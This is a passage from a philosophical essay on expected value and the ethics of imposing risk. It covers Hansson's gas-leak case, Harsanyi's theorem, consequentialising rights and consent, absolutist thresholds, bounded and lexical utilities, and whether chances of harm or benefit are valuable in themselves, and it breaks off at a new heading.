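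A separate difficulty is that each person's utility scale has its own unit, so the theorem alone allows Ann's wellbeing to count for more than Ben's. An impartiality premise can determine how much weight each person gets, but only if there are facts about how one person's gains compare with another's. Broome, in *Modern utilitarianism*, writes that a great many economists gave up utilitarianism because they could find no basis for such comparisons in people's preferences.

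Harsanyi's replies to Sen were weak. He accused Sen of a "camouflage operation", in which one follows utilitarian policies but refuses to call the utilities welfare. Broome offers a better argument for Harsanyi's position. On a natural account, one gain in wellbeing is larger than another if it counts for more when the two are weighed against each other. Utilities represent how gains and losses count within one person's gambles. That alone is weak evidence that they measure wellbeing, because a gamble might be worse simply for being risky. But if Harsanyi's premises are true, the same utilities also represent how gains count between people, which makes it more plausible that they measure wellbeing. In *Measurement Theory and the Foundations of Utilitarianism*, Weymark (2005) granted that a related proposal by Broome and Mathias Risse draws on a feature of expected utility theory that he and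 Sen had ignored, but he denied that it settles the normative question.

The philosopher Hilary Greaves argues in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism* that the dispute is about words. She imagines a mover of cubic packages asking whether a package twice as big needs a doorway twice as wide. The question has no answer until someone decides whether "twice as big" refers to the length of a side, the area of a face or the volume. In her view, "wellbeing" was similarly vague before the 1940s. People could say which of two lives was better, but their usage did not settle what it meant for one improvement to be twice as large as another, so she thinks Harsanyi was entitled to settle it by using the utility scale.

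This clears Harsanyi of having confused two quantities. But if utility measures wellbeing by stipulation, then Bernoulli's hypothesis is true by stipulation too, and nobody can use it to show that caution about wellbeing is a mistake. A cautious person is then just someone for whom further improvements count as smaller gains in wellbeing. Dietrich (2026) argues in *Welfare vs. Utility* that utility instead mixes how well off a person is with her attitude to risks to her welfare. He also argues that Harsanyi tacitly assumes a society neutral towards such risks, which overrules people's own attitudes. He would have society adopt their average attitude instead.

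Hardly any of this matters for Hansson's gas leak, though. Suppose the only thing at stake for each person is whether she lives. The scale then has only two points, so there are no intermediate distances to argue about. If Harsanyi's three premises are true and everyone counts equally, each death lowers overall value by the same amount, and the better option is the one with fewer expected deaths. That option is sending in the repairman, which has 0.9 expected deaths rather than 10. To deny that sending him in is better, Hansson has to reject a premise, because saying that utility is not wellbeing doesn't avoid the conclusion.

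### The long run

An older argument for expected value relies on the law of large numbers rather than on any of these axioms. If someone takes the same gamble enough times, and the results are independent, her average result is overwhelmingly likely to be close to the expected value. Maximising expected value is then a reliable way to end up with more.

Hansson accepts this for cases like road safety. Suppose a region can expect 300 traffic deaths a year if seat belts are compulsory and 400 if they are optional. Because so many separate accidents contribute to these totals, about 100 more people a year will actually die if belts are optional. If the deaths are independent, the chance that deaths in a given year would be no lower with compulsory belts is only about 1 in 10,000. Someone who wants fewer deaths can therefore choose compulsory belts without relying on a theory of rational preference.

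Hansson contrasts this with a single choice between a 0.001 probability of an accident that kills 50 people and a 0.1 probability of an accident that kills one. The first option has fewer expected deaths, 0.05 against 0.1, but nobody can know beforehand that it will lead to fewer actual deaths. If the choice is made only once, he sees no compelling reason to decide by expected deaths.

His figures don't support his point very well. If the two dangers are independent, the first option has about a 10% chance of turning out better than the second and a 0.1% chance of turning out worse, so a person who ignored expected values and chose the option more likely to turn out better would choose it too. The example works better if the large accident kills 200. The expected deaths are then 0.2 for the first option and 0.1 for the second, so expected value favours the second option, with its 0.1 chance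 of a single death, even though that option is about 100 times likelier to turn out worse than to turn out better. The law of large numbers gives no reason to choose it when the choice is made only once.

Defenders of expected value can reply that few choices stand alone. A regulator can decide once to minimise expected deaths in every decision about car safety equipment, and the accidents will average out over the whole group of decisions. Hansson calls this a "metadecision" and agrees that it can justify following expected utility even for a rare event.

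The rarer the event, the larger the group has to be. Suppose the regulator faces Hansson's original choice 1,000 times. The option with the small accidents will kill about 100 people. The option with the large ones will kill 50 on average, but has about an 8% chance of killing 150 or more. After 100,000 such choices, the totals will be near 10,000 and 5,000, and the option with the large accidents is practically certain to kill fewer people.

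Hansson sees a practical and an absolute limit to bundling. In practice, people can only handle decisions in manageable groups, and the grouping can change the result. For example, officials may give protecting workers against radiation a different priority depending on whether they group it with other radiation problems or with other workplace hazards. The absolute limit is that some disasters, such as a nuclear war, are too large to average out even if everyone maximised expected utility in every decision. Bundling also fails when the gambles are not independent. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a patient who is still ill after one course of antibiotics is more likely to stay ill after the next, because resistant bacteria may have spread.

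Even where the averaging works, it only makes totals predictable. In 100 gas leaks like Hansson's, a policy of sending in the repairman would kill about 90 repairmen, and a policy of releasing the gas would kill about 1,000 neighbours. For anyone who already thinks the total is what matters, this is a powerful reason to send the repairmen in. Hansson's complaint about fairness applies to the policy as much as to a single leak.

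### Does the independence axiom beg the question?

Hansson denies the derivation principle, but anyone who accepts the axioms for overall betterness has to accept it, because equally good outcomes get equal utilities and nothing else about them affects expected utility. The theorem is therefore not neutral evidence against him. It could still be a good argument if the assumptions he has to reject have independent support.

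One of these assumptions, stochasticism, isn't among the four axioms but is built into the objects that von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem ranks. The theorem ranks lotteries, and a lottery is just a set of outcomes with probabilities. The aimed brick and the carelessly thrown brick, each with a one in ten chance of killing somebody, are therefore the same lottery unless the description of the outcomes includes what the thrower intended.

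Independence rules out Hansson's concern about concentrated danger. Suppose there are only two neighbours, Karin and Lars, in the version of the gas leak where exactly one person dies whatever happens. If the repairman stays out, a coin toss decides which of them dies. Suppose also that all three deaths are equally bad. By independence, we can replace Karin's death on heads with the repairman's without making the gamble better or worse, and then do the same with Lars's death on tails. The repairman now dies however the coin lands, so the original gamble was no better than sending him in. The same argument works for 10,000 neighbours, with more replacements.

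The usual defence of the axiom is that only one of the possible outcomes will happen. The ingredients of a meal can spoil each other because the diner eats them together. Heads and tails never occur together, so what would have happened on tails can't make the outcome on heads any better or worse. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on uncertainty lists a close relative, the "sure thing principle". On this principle, if someone ought to choose an option supposing that an event occurs, and also supposing that it does not, then she ought to choose it, provided she has no influence on the event.

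The "only one will happen" defence is strong when only one person's health is at stake. If Jill's patient recovers, the fact that he might have died does not make him less healthy. The defence is much weaker when the question is whether several people were treated fairly. If Karin dies, her complaint depends partly on whether anybody else was exposed to the same danger, which is a fact about what might have happened. The economist Peter Diamond rejected Harsanyi's second premise in 1967 because of a case like this. Using the defence against Hansson here does beg the question, since it assumes that unrealised possibilities do not affect the outcome in any way that anyone should care about.

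Defenders of independence can also try to show that people who violate it get into trouble. Suppose a decision-maker thinks a coin toss is better than certain death for any particular person, and the coin selects Karin. Karin will now certainly die unless the coin is tossed again, so by the decision-maker's own standard she should toss again. The same is true after every toss, so she will never reach a decision. The obvious reply is that Karin has already had her chance. But if that matters, Karin's death after a fair toss is a different outcome from Karin's death by decree, and the two need not have the same utility. Once the outcomes include this difference, the decision-maker's preference for the toss no longer violates independence. Independence then gives her no reason to send the repairman in, and knowing how bad each death is isn't enough to work out the value of tossing the coin.

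## Counting consent, rights and agency as part of the outcome

Consequentialists can treat most of Hansson's cases in the same way as the coin toss, by describing the outcomes more fully. If a critic objects that expected value ignores a broken promise, an infringed right or a lack of consent, consequentialists can include it in the outcome and give it a value. Philosophers call this *consequentialising*. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Consequentializing* describes it as keeping the principle that an act is right if no available alternative has a higher-ranked outcome, and finding a ranking that gives the same verdicts as some non-consequentialist theory.

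For a risky action, the procedure has four steps.

1. Take an act that the non-consequentialist theory forbids, such as killing one person to save two.
2. Describe its outcome broadly enough to include the act. One person is dead, two are alive, and the agent has violated someone's right not to be killed.
3. Give the violation enough disvalue that this outcome ranks below the one in which the agent lets the two people die.
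4. If the act only might violate the right, multiply the value of each enlarged outcome by its probability and add up the results.

If violating a right or duty simply makes an outcome worse, two violations are worse than one, so an agent ought to commit one to stop other people from committing two. Most people who believe in rights and duties reject this. They think, for example, that Abe should not break a promise even to prevent Bert and Carl from each breaking one. Consequentialisers usually respond by letting the ranking of outcomes vary with the agent. Abe has a special responsibility for his own promises, so he should prefer the outcome in which he keeps his, but a bystander has no reason to share that preference.

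If every moral theory could be restated like this, "maximise the good" would exclude nothing. Brown (2011), in *Consequentialize This*, argues that some theories resist. He defines a consequentialist theory as one that permits exactly the best available outcomes on a single ranking, and proves that any such theory meets three conditions:

- **Agent neutrality.** Two agents who choose among the same outcomes get the same verdict. Abe's special concern for his own promises violates this.
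- **No moral dilemmas.** Some option is always permissible. A theory of absolute rights violates this if an agent can face a choice in which every option infringes somebody's right.
- **Dominance.** If one outcome is permissible and another is wrong in some choice, the other is wrong in every choice that includes them both.

"Satisficing" theories, which require only good enough results, violate dominance. Suppose an option is permissible if it produces at least 80% as much wellbeing as every alternative. If three options produce 80, 100 and 120 units, the 100-unit option is permissible and the 80-unit option is wrong. If the third option instead produces 60, the 80-unit option becomes permissible too, and no fixed ranking gives both verdicts.

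Brown thinks his result is good news for consequentialism, because it shows that the view has content. Consequentialisers who use agent-relative rankings have to reject his demand for a single ranking. For simplicity, Brown considers only what is right given the actual outcomes, so his proof doesn't cover step 4.

### Why take expectations of the enlarged outcomes?

Graham Oddie and Peter Milne defended that step in 1991. As Lazar summarises their argument in *Duty and Doubt*, raising an outcome's probability by 0.01 should matter equally whether it goes from 0.1 to 0.11 or from 0.9 to 0.91. If every hundredth counts the same, an outcome with a probability of 0.5 has half the weight of a certain one, which is the weight it gets when its value is multiplied by its probability.

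Lazar is a deontologist, meaning roughly that he thinks it is sometimes wrong to bring about the best outcome and sometimes permissible not to. He accepts Oddie and Milne's conclusion but calls their defence of the premise "table-thumping". He argues instead that anyone who can change an option's score by adjusting the weight of a probability can make the same change by adjusting the utility. Probabilities represent the evidence, so an adjustment made for moral reasons belongs in the utilities.

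This makes expected utility very hard to refute with examples, because one can always attribute a counterexample to wrongly assigned utilities. Lazar nevertheless rejects the rule that an agent must choose the option with the highest expected utility. He thinks he may turn a trolley away from ten people towards two, and may save his son from one trolley rather than save ten strangers from another. But he thinks he may not turn a trolley away from his son towards two people. On a single scale these judgments look inconsistent, because saving his son seems to outweigh saving the ten, which outweighs killing the two. Lazar resolves this by separately measuring how strongly a reason *justifies* an act and how strongly it *requires* one.

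Colyvan, Cox and Steele (2010) conclude in *Modelling the moral dimension of decisions* that standard decision theory can accommodate plausible versions of non-consequentialist theories, but that other versions fit less easily.

### What the repairman's rights would have to weigh

Suppose that in the gas leak each neighbour's death has a value of −1, and the repairman's death on the decision-maker's orders has a value of −w. The expected value is then −0.9w for sending him in and −10 for releasing the gas, so releasing the gas is better only if w exceeds about 11. In Hansson's later version, with a hundred neighbours and one expected death among them, w needs to exceed only about 1.1.

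We can set the weight w using judgments about cases where the outcomes are certain. Suppose someone thinks it right to order the repairman to his certain death only if more than five neighbours would otherwise be certain to die. Her w is then 5, and sending him in has an expected value of −4.5. She should send him in if spreading the danger would mean ten expected deaths, but spread the danger if it would mean only one. Many readers will find both verdicts about right. A consequentialist can therefore give the man's rights considerable weight, keep using expected values, and disagree with Hansson only about how heavily those rights weigh against the neighbours' expected deaths.

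Consent also changes the calculation. If the repairman volunteers, nobody infringes his rights, so w falls to 1 and sending him in has an expected value of −0.9. He should then go in both versions. If w was 5 without his consent, gaining it changes the expected value by as much as 3.6 expected deaths among the neighbours. If he accepted emergency duties when he took the job but does not want to go today, w might be somewhere in between.

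So far this favours the repairman, because the neighbours haven't consented either. If the decision-maker poisons them by releasing the gas, she presumably infringes their rights too. Let each of their deaths have a value of −v. Releasing the gas is then better only if w is more than about 11 times v. If every infringement counts equally, the weights cancel and the repairman should go. A general respect for rights therefore doesn't support releasing the gas. Supporting it would require an objection to ordering a man to his probable death that doesn't also apply to poisoning bystanders. One possible objection is that the order uses him as a means, while the neighbours would die as a side effect.

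### Thresholds and the two skiers

Absolutists reject any finite weight because they think nobody may kill an innocent person, however many lives it would save. But like rights theorists, they can't ban every *risk* of killing without ruling out driving, so they too set a limit on the probability of breaking the constraint.

Frank Jackson and Michael Smith argued against this proposal with a case retold in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on uncertainty. Two skiers are heading down different parts of a mountain. Each will start an avalanche that kills a different group of ten people, and the only way to save each group is to shoot the skier who endangers it. The absolutist may shoot a skier who means to kill, but not one who doesn't know about the danger. She can't tell which kind either skier is.

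Suppose the limit is 5%, and each skier independently has a 4% chance of being innocent. She may shoot either skier alone, but not both, because the chance that at least one is innocent is 1 − 0.96², or about 7.8%. She could avoid this result by judging each shot separately. But if a single bullet would pass through both skiers, there is only one act, with a 7.8% risk, so she may not shoot, and it is hard to believe that the number of bullets matters.

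Ronen Aboodi, Adi Borer and David Enoch replied in 2008 that the limit should apply to each potential victim. On this view, the absolutist may shoot both skiers, with one bullet or two, because the chance of wronging each is 4%. This fits the idea that rights belong to individuals. Applying the limit to each person also changes the verdict in the gas leak, if we assume that the constraint covers both responses and the limit is 1%. Applied to the total chance of killing anybody, the limit forbids both responses, since that chance is 90% if the repairman goes in and more than 99.99% if he doesn't. The decision-maker then faces a moral dilemma of the kind that Brown's definition excludes. Applied to each person, the limit forbids sending the repairman in but permits releasing the gas, because each neighbour's risk is only 0.1%.

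The reply has two problems. First, the limit still doesn't stop several acts from together putting the same person in much greater danger, since ten independent risks of 0.9% give her about an 8.6% chance of death. Second, as Michael Huemer pointed out, the limit favours exposing any number of people to risks just below it over exposing one person to a risk just above it. If the limit is 1%, the decision-maker may not expose the repairman to a 1.1% chance of death, but she may expose 10,000 neighbours to a 0.9% chance each, which would kill about 90 of them. Hansson's concern for the person who bears the most danger doesn't commit him to anything like this.

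### Infinite and lexical weights

Absolutists could drop the threshold and give violations an enormous disvalue instead. Pruss (2022), in *another thought on consequentializing*, thinks this has very implausible results when someone is unsure whether a constraint applies. Suppose nobody should break a certain constraint even to save a million lives. An agent can save 10,000 people by an act that almost everyone considers permissible, but a few morally sensitive people think the constraint forbids it, and she gives their view a 1% chance of being right. If breaking the constraint is worse than a million deaths, a 1% chance of breaking it is worse than 10,000 deaths, so she has to let the 10,000 die.

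Assigning an outcome infinite disvalue creates a worse problem. In *How to Model Lexical Priority*, Martin Smith (2025) imagines a doctor whose patient will die without treatment. Three drugs would cure him, but their probabilities of causing a fatal reaction are 0.2, 0.01 and 0.00000001. The doctor should obviously choose the safest. But if a fatal reaction has infinite disvalue, any positive probability of one gives a drug an expected value of minus infinity. All three drugs therefore have the same expected value, and the theory permits her to choose any of them.

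*Lexical* utilities solve this problem. They assign each outcome a list of numbers. We compare outcomes by the first number and use the second only to break ties, as a dictionary orders words by their first letter and then their second. If a death is (−1, 0) and a headache is (0, −1), a single death is worse than any number of headaches. We calculate expectations separately for each position in the list. The three drugs get (−0.2, 0), (−0.01, 0) and (−0.00000001, 0), so the safest ranks highest.

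The difficulty is that ties in the first position almost never happen. Driving to the pharmacy to buy a friend painkillers has a minute chance of killing somebody, so it ranks below leaving any number of headaches untreated. Decision theorists call this kind of result "fanatical", because the agent must reduce the chance of a violation no matter how much else is lost.

In 2018, Chad Lee-Stronach proposed combining lexical utilities with a rule that lets the agent ignore very small probabilities. Smith shows that what this rule permits can depend on how the agent divides up the outcomes. Suppose she may ignore outcomes less likely than 1 in 5 million, and she wants to give her friend a painkiller from a pile of 10 million pills. If one pill is poisoned, the chance of death is 1 in 10 million, which she may ignore. If ten are poisoned, the chance is 1 in a million, which she may not ignore.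 But she could also list ten separate outcomes, one for each poisoned pill, and ignore them all because each has a chance of 1 in 10 million, even though her friend's danger is the same. Smith's own solution is to ignore outcomes that are sufficiently *abnormal*, whatever their probability.

### Bounded utilities

Barrington (2022), in *Deontological decision theory*, describes a difficulty for absolutists. If some amount of good outweighs a small risk of violating a duty, then a larger amount should apparently outweigh a larger risk, and eventually a certain violation. Lazar and Lee-Stronach (2019) and Black (2020) avoid this by limiting how much utility saving lives can add. Each extra life saved adds less utility than the one before, and the total stays below a fixed bound, while the disutility of a killing is much greater than that bound.

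The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on uncertainty sets an upper bound of 100 on the utility of saving lives and a utility of −1,000 for killing an innocent person. If the utility of saving n lives is 100n/(n + 9), an agent may risk killing someone as long as 1,000 times the probability of killing them is less than the utility of the lives she will save.

| Lives saved | Utility | Risk of killing must be below |
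| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 10 | 1% |
| 9 | 50 | 5% |
| 91 | 91 | 9.1% |
| Any number | Less than 100 | 10% |

In this model, it is never permissible to do something that is certain to kill someone, however many lives it would save, but it is permissible to take a small risk of killing someone for a good enough reason. This is the best of the absolutist models discussed here, because it has the flexibility of a threshold without the sharp cutoff.

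The ceiling also has strange effects. On the formula above, saving 891 people has a utility of 99, and saving all 8 billion people on Earth has a utility of almost exactly 100. The agent should therefore save 891 people for certain rather than take a 98% chance of saving everyone. If a lottery picks the 891 from the whole population, each person has about a 1 in 9 million chance of survival, compared with 98% under the alternative. The formula then violates ex ante Pareto, because it ranks an option higher even though it gives every person a worse prospect.

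If the same curve applies to losses, the agent becomes reckless when things are bad. If everyone on Earth were about to die, she would rather take a 1% chance of saving them all than save 7 billion for certain, because a billion deaths are almost as bad as 8 billion on her scale. Someone who adopts bounded utilities to respect a constraint on killing has to accept these results even in cases where nobody is considering killing anyone.

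### Risk-taking is not part of any single outcome

All these models assume that everything morally important about a risky act is part of at least one of its possible outcomes. Hansson replies, in his Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on risk, that the moral significance of taking a risk is not an inherent property of any of these outcomes, however broadly they are described.

If the repairman goes in on orders and comes out alive, the outcome counts as perfectly good, because the weight w applied only to his death. Many people would say that the decision-maker wronged him anyway. A consequentialist can account for this by attaching a penalty to the order itself, whether he lives or dies. With a penalty of 10, sending him in has an expected value of −10.9, and releasing the gas is better. But if the chance of an explosion were 1 in 1,000 instead of 0.9, the same penalty would give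 −10.001, and the decision-maker would still have to release the gas and kill about ten people. That is absurd, so the penalty has to shrink as the danger does, which makes the value of his coming out alive depend on how likely he was to die.

Expected utility theory normally doesn't let the utility of an outcome depend on its own probability or on what else could have happened. A consequentialist can get around this rule by counting the chance of death as part of the outcome. But she can't work out the value of that chance from cases with known outcomes, because nobody in those cases faces a chance of death between 0 and 1.

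Lazar is willing to let utilities depend on such facts. He thinks a soldier's killing of an innocent person is worse the more likely it was, when the soldier acted, that the victim was innocent, because taking a greater risk of wronging someone shows her more disrespect. This keeps the formula intact but concedes much of what Hansson wanted, since someone has to judge how disrespectful each degree of risk is before the formula can be applied.

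Tenenbaum, in *Action, Deontology, and Risk* (2017), rejects the "multiplicative model", which handles risk by multiplying probabilities by values. He argues that when an agent can't know that a certain act is in her power, the actions available to her are essentially different, so her choice is not a "risk-weighted" version of a choice under certainty. Jackson's drug example can illustrate this. Jill can't simply choose to cure John completely, because she doesn't know which drug would do it. She can choose to prescribe a drug that will either cure him or kill him.

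This may not trouble a consequentialist, since she evaluates acts by what they might bring about. It is more serious for a deontologist, whose principles are about actions. A prohibition on killing doesn't obviously imply a prohibition half as strong on prescribing a drug that has an even chance of killing. If Tenenbaum is right, someone who consequentialises a duty and then takes expectations starts from the wrong list of actions.

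### Peterson's dimension of risk

Martin Peterson accepts that risk needs separate treatment but wants to remain a consequentialist. In *The Dimensions of Consequentialism* (2013), he proposes that several irreducible moral dimensions, including wellbeing, equality and risk, together determine how right an act is. On his view, rightness comes in degrees. If one option gives Alice 100 units of wellbeing and Bob 50, and another gives each of them 60, he holds that the unequal option is right with respect to wellbeing, the equal one is right with respect to equality, and neither is entirely right.

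Peterson's multi-dimensional consequentialism gives a disappointing result in Jackson's drug case, though it sounds like what Hansson is asking for. Peterson measures an act's rightness in the risk dimension by the probability that it will have the best consequences. In *Multi-Dimensional Consequentialism and Risk*, Andrić and Tanyi (2015) apply this measure to Jackson's three drugs. The two drugs that might kill John are each right to degree 0.5, and the safe drug is right to degree 0, because it is certain not to be best. Peterson also recommends choosing at random, with each option's probability set by its moral force across all the dimensions. Andrić and Tanyi calculate that the safe drug has no moral force, so Jill would never prescribe it.

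They add that the other dimensions depend on actual consequences, which nobody knows beforehand, so the theory can't guide action any better than actual-outcome consequentialism. They also see no good way to fix this. Putting expected value into the risk dimension helps with Jill's case, but the other dimensions still depend on actual consequences. If Peterson made those probabilistic too, he would no longer need a separate dimension for risk, and his theory would become an ordinary expected-value theory with several kinds of value.

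His measure also leaves out Hansson's concern that a 0.9 chance of death is a burden on the repairman himself. If the neighbours' fates are independent, releasing the gas has only about a 1 in 2,200 chance of killing no more people than sending in the repairman would, so on his measure releasing it is almost entirely wrong in the risk dimension.

### Does a copied ranking explain anything?

Some philosophers consequentialise a theory without believing the result. Lazar has described his interest in consequentialising as purely instrumental, because it lets him apply decision theory to a deontological theory. A ranking only has to give the right verdicts for this purpose. Colyvan, Cox and Steele leave open whether a model that gives the right verdicts also captures the motivation for the theory it models.

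Philosophers who actually want to be consequentialists need to do more than match another theory's verdicts, because matching them is easy. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on consequentialising points out that a Kantian could reproduce every verdict of Bentham's utilitarianism by declaring that an act respects humanity if and only if it maximises pleasure. Hardly anyone would conclude that respect for humanity explains those verdicts.

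About a century ago, E. F. Carritt and W. D. Ross raised the underlying objection that if breaking a promise is bad, it is bad only because it is wrong. The disvalue in step 3 would then just record a verdict reached in some other way. More recently, Christopher Howard has argued that the ranking gives the wrong reason. If the mafia will kill five strangers unless you kill a sixth, Howard thinks you should refuse because of the value of the person you would kill, not because you ought to prefer an outcome in which you haven't killed anyone. Consequentialisers can answer that the victim's value makes it right for you to prefer the outcome in which you don't kill her, and that this preference makes killing her wrong. This answer is consistent, but it explains the wrongness mostly by the victim's value, so it isn't clear what the ranking adds.

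Under risk, the ranking can help someone decide what to do, provided she sets the weights independently of the case she is deciding. If she settles on a w of 5 by thinking about certain deaths, she can use it to work out what to do about the gas leak, and she may reach an answer she hadn't already decided on. If she picks a w of 12 because she wants to release the gas, the calculation adds nothing to the opinion she already had.

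Rights and consent also can't explain every preference for spreading danger. Suppose two clouds of gas escape by accident. One is drifting towards a man who will have a 0.9 chance of dying, and the other towards a hundred people who will each have a 0.01 chance. A rescuer can stop only one cloud. She infringes nobody's rights whichever she stops, so every death has the same weight, and protecting the hundred has the higher expected value because it prevents 1 expected death rather than 0.9. Anyone who thinks she may protect the man instead has to justify that by the size of the danger he faces.

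## Treating a chance of harm as bad in itself

A consequentialist who wants the rescuer to protect the man from the gas cloud can say that the man's 0.9 chance of death is bad in itself, in addition to the death it may lead to. This is also the most direct answer to Hansson's claim that risk-taking is not part of any outcome. If a chance of harm is bad in itself, the outcome for a repairman who comes out of the machine room alive is still worse than for one who was never in danger.

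### One kidney and two patients

The best-known argument for valuing chances involves a benefit rather than a harm. Diamond made it in 1967 as an objection to Harsanyi's theorem. *Fairness and risk attitudes* (Bradley and Stefánsson 2023) sets it in a hospital that has one kidney and two patients, Ann and Bob, who need it equally, would benefit equally and have waited equally long. The doctors can give the kidney to one of them or toss a coin. Let the utility be 1 whichever patient gets it.

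| Option | Heads | Tails | Expected utility |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Toss a coin | Ann gets it (1) | Bob gets it (1) | 1 |
| Give it to Ann | Ann gets it (1) | Ann gets it (1) | 1 |
| Give it to Bob | Bob gets it (1) | Bob gets it (1) | 1 |

Many people think the toss is better than either alternative because it gives both patients what Diamond called a "fair shake". Expected utility theory ranks all three options equally. Changing the utilities can't make the toss the best option, because its expected utility is always the average of the other two, and an average can't be higher than both of the numbers it averages.

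Maximin, a more cautious formula, also produces a three-way tie, since the worst result is the same in every row. Bradley and Stefánsson show that the tie remains under any method that first values the final outcomes without regard to their chances and then combines those values. All such methods imply that two options are equally good if their outcomes are equally good in every possible state of the world.

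### Broome's repair and its limits

Broome responds that the table leaves out unfairness. If the doctors give the kidney to Ann without a toss, Bob goes without it and they have also treated him unfairly. According to *Treating Broome Fairly*, the basic principle of Broome's theory of fairness is to treat equal claims equally. The doctors can't give both patients a kidney, but they can give them equal chances of one. If unfairness lowers an outcome's value by 0.1, the toss still scores 1 and each of the other options scores 0.9, so Diamond's preference satisfies all the axioms.

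The problem is that the same move can make any set of preferences consistent. The traveller whose preferences among Amsterdam, Bangkok and Cardiff formed a cycle could claim that Amsterdam with Cardiff as the alternative is a different holiday from Amsterdam with Bangkok as the alternative. She would then be ranking more than three holidays, and the cycle would disappear. In *Weighing Goods* (1991), Broome limits the move by counting two outcomes as different only if they differ in a way that makes it rational to prefer one to the other. Losing a fair toss and losing to favouritism differ in this way. The traveller's two Amsterdam holidays presumably do not, unless she can point to a difference between them worth caring about.

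Someone therefore has to decide which preferences are reasonable before the axioms can rule anything out. Broome used this to argue against "moderate Humeanism", the view that any coherent set of preferences is rationally acceptable. *Rational preferences and reindividuation of relevant alternatives in decision theory* defends the view, replying that standard decision theory assumes a description that already captures everything relevant to the agent. That may be a good defence of decision theory, but it leaves the moral judgements to whoever writes the description.

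Bradley and Stefánsson (2015), in *Counterfactual Desirability*, think Broome was right to enlarge the outcomes but find his repair incomplete, because it labels one outcome fair and another unfair without explaining what about the lottery makes the difference. There is also a technical problem. Broome worked in Leonard Savage's version of expected utility theory, where the standard proofs require a ranking of every possible assignment of outcomes to states of the world. One such assignment gives "Bob loses a fair toss" on both heads and tails, which is impossible because Bob never had a chance if he loses however the coin lands.

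### Chances and might-have-beens

Richard Jeffrey's decision theory doesn't need these impossible options. It assigns propositions a value called *desirability*. A proposition's desirability is the average desirability of the ways it could be true, weighted by how likely each way is if the proposition is true. Stefánsson and Bradley (2015), in *How Valuable are Chances?*, add propositions about chances, such as "Bob had a 0.5 chance of the kidney". The theory can then represent people as caring about a chance in the same way they care about anything else.

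They argue against what they call *Chance Neutrality*, the principle that once you know whether something happened, it should not matter to you how likely it was. Suppose you get home and find that one of your car's wheels was so loose that only luck kept it on. Chance Neutrality implies that the danger was not bad in any way, since the wheel stayed on. In another of their examples, Bob's father plans to give a spare watch to Bob's sibling. Bob doesn't want the watch, but he is outraged at having no chance of getting it, and he calms down when his father agrees to toss a coin for it.

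Chance Neutrality has some intuitive support too. *Chance Neutrality and the Swamping Problem for Reliabilism* (2017) describes someone who finds a lottery ticket. Before the draw, she can reasonably hope it came from a small lottery, where her odds are better. Once she knows the ticket has won, it seems irrational to care which lottery it came from. The principle is convincing for the winning ticket but much less so for the watch, probably because the watch raises the question of how Bob's father treats his children.

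Stefánsson and Bradley's main result connects Chance Neutrality to expected value. Let L be the proposition that outcomes A₁, A₂, … have chances p₁, p₂, …, V be desirability, and P be the agent's degree of belief.

1. By Jeffrey's theory, V(L) is the sum of V(Aᵢ and L) × P(Aᵢ given L).
2. By Chance Neutrality, V(Aᵢ and L) = V(Aᵢ), because the chances no longer matter once the outcome is known.
3. By David Lewis's "Principal Principle", which tells people to match their beliefs to the chances they know, P(Aᵢ given L) = pᵢ.
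4. So V(L) is the sum of pᵢ × V(Aᵢ), which is the expected-value formula.

Anyone who accepts Jeffrey's theory and Lewis's principle but rejects the formula for known chances must therefore reject Chance Neutrality. Stefánsson and Bradley reject the formula because of a theorem by the economist Matthew Rabin. It concerns someone who is cautious about money only because each extra dollar matters less to her than the last. If she would turn down an even chance of losing $100 or gaining $110 however rich she was, she must also turn down an even chance of losing $1,000 or gaining any sum, however large. Stefánsson and Bradley think the first refusal can be reasonable but the second is absurd. This is a good argument that people may care about chances in their own gambles, but it doesn't show that a chance of death is morally bad in itself when someone else bears the risk.

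*Counterfactual Desirability* fits Diamond's case more closely by adding propositions about what would have happened. Suppose the coin lands heads and Bob gets the kidney. Diamond prefers a case where Ann would have got it on tails to one where Bob would have got it either way. This preference explains what the label "fair" left unexplained, because the fairness consists in a relation between what happened and what might have happened. In *Fair Chance and Modal Consequentialism* (2015), Stefánsson presents a theory of this kind, "modal consequentialism", on which the value of an actual outcome often depends on what could have been.

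Treating a chance of harm as bad in itself means giving up a condition called *separability*, which corresponds to von Neumann and Morgenstern's independence axiom. Separability requires a choice between two options to depend only on the states of the world in which they differ. Tossing the coin and giving the kidney to Ann differ only on tails, so under separability anyone who prefers the toss must prefer that Bob get the kidney on tails. Tossing the coin and giving the kidney to Bob differ only on heads, so she must also prefer that Ann get it on heads. These preferences contradict each other if it makes no difference in itself how the coin lands.

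Separability is easy to confuse with *ethical actualism*, the view that only what actually happens matters. Bradley and Stefánsson point out that the usual defence of separability, that heads and tails can't both happen, supports ethical actualism at most. Someone could think that what might have happened matters and still value each possibility independently of the others. Expected utility theory needs both conditions, and Diamond's preference violates both.

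### How bad would a chance have to be?

In the example of the two clouds, treating a chance of death as bad in itself favours the man only if the badness grows faster than the chance does. If the badness were proportional to the chance, adding it would be like multiplying every option's expected deaths by the same number, and the ranking wouldn't change.

Suppose a chance p of death is as bad in itself as k × p² deaths, whether or not the person dies. Adding this to the expected deaths gives a total of 0.9 + 0.81k if the rescuer leaves the man in danger, and 1 + 0.01k if she leaves the hundred in danger, with a 0.01 chance of death each. She should protect the man if k is more than 0.125, so a modest concern about large individual dangers is enough. In the original gas leak, with its 10,000 neighbours, releasing the gas is better only if k is more than about 11.4. With a k of 1, the repairman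 should go in, and the rescuer should protect the man from the cloud. These verdicts are at least as attractive as those we got earlier by giving weight to the repairman's rights, and they don't depend on anyone having infringed a right.

Judgments about certain deaths still can't tell us how large k is, because every certain death costs the same 1 + k.

Bradley and Stefánsson (2023) make a similar proposal about benefits. They argue that chances of a good have decreasing marginal value, so a 50% chance of a kidney is worth more than half as much as a kidney. If it is worth 0.6 as much, the toss gives Ann and Bob chances worth 1.2 kidneys in total, and even a utilitarian should prefer it to giving either of them the kidney outright. Bradley and Stefánsson add that having a chance is good for a person whether or not she wants it. An awkward implication is that if chances are worth more to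 adventurous people than to anxious ones, a utilitarian should sometimes weight the lottery in favour of the adventurous. They accept this in principle, but think planners should usually keep lotteries equal, because planners rarely know people's attitudes to risk and shouldn't reward people for becoming less cautious.

### The driver nobody notices

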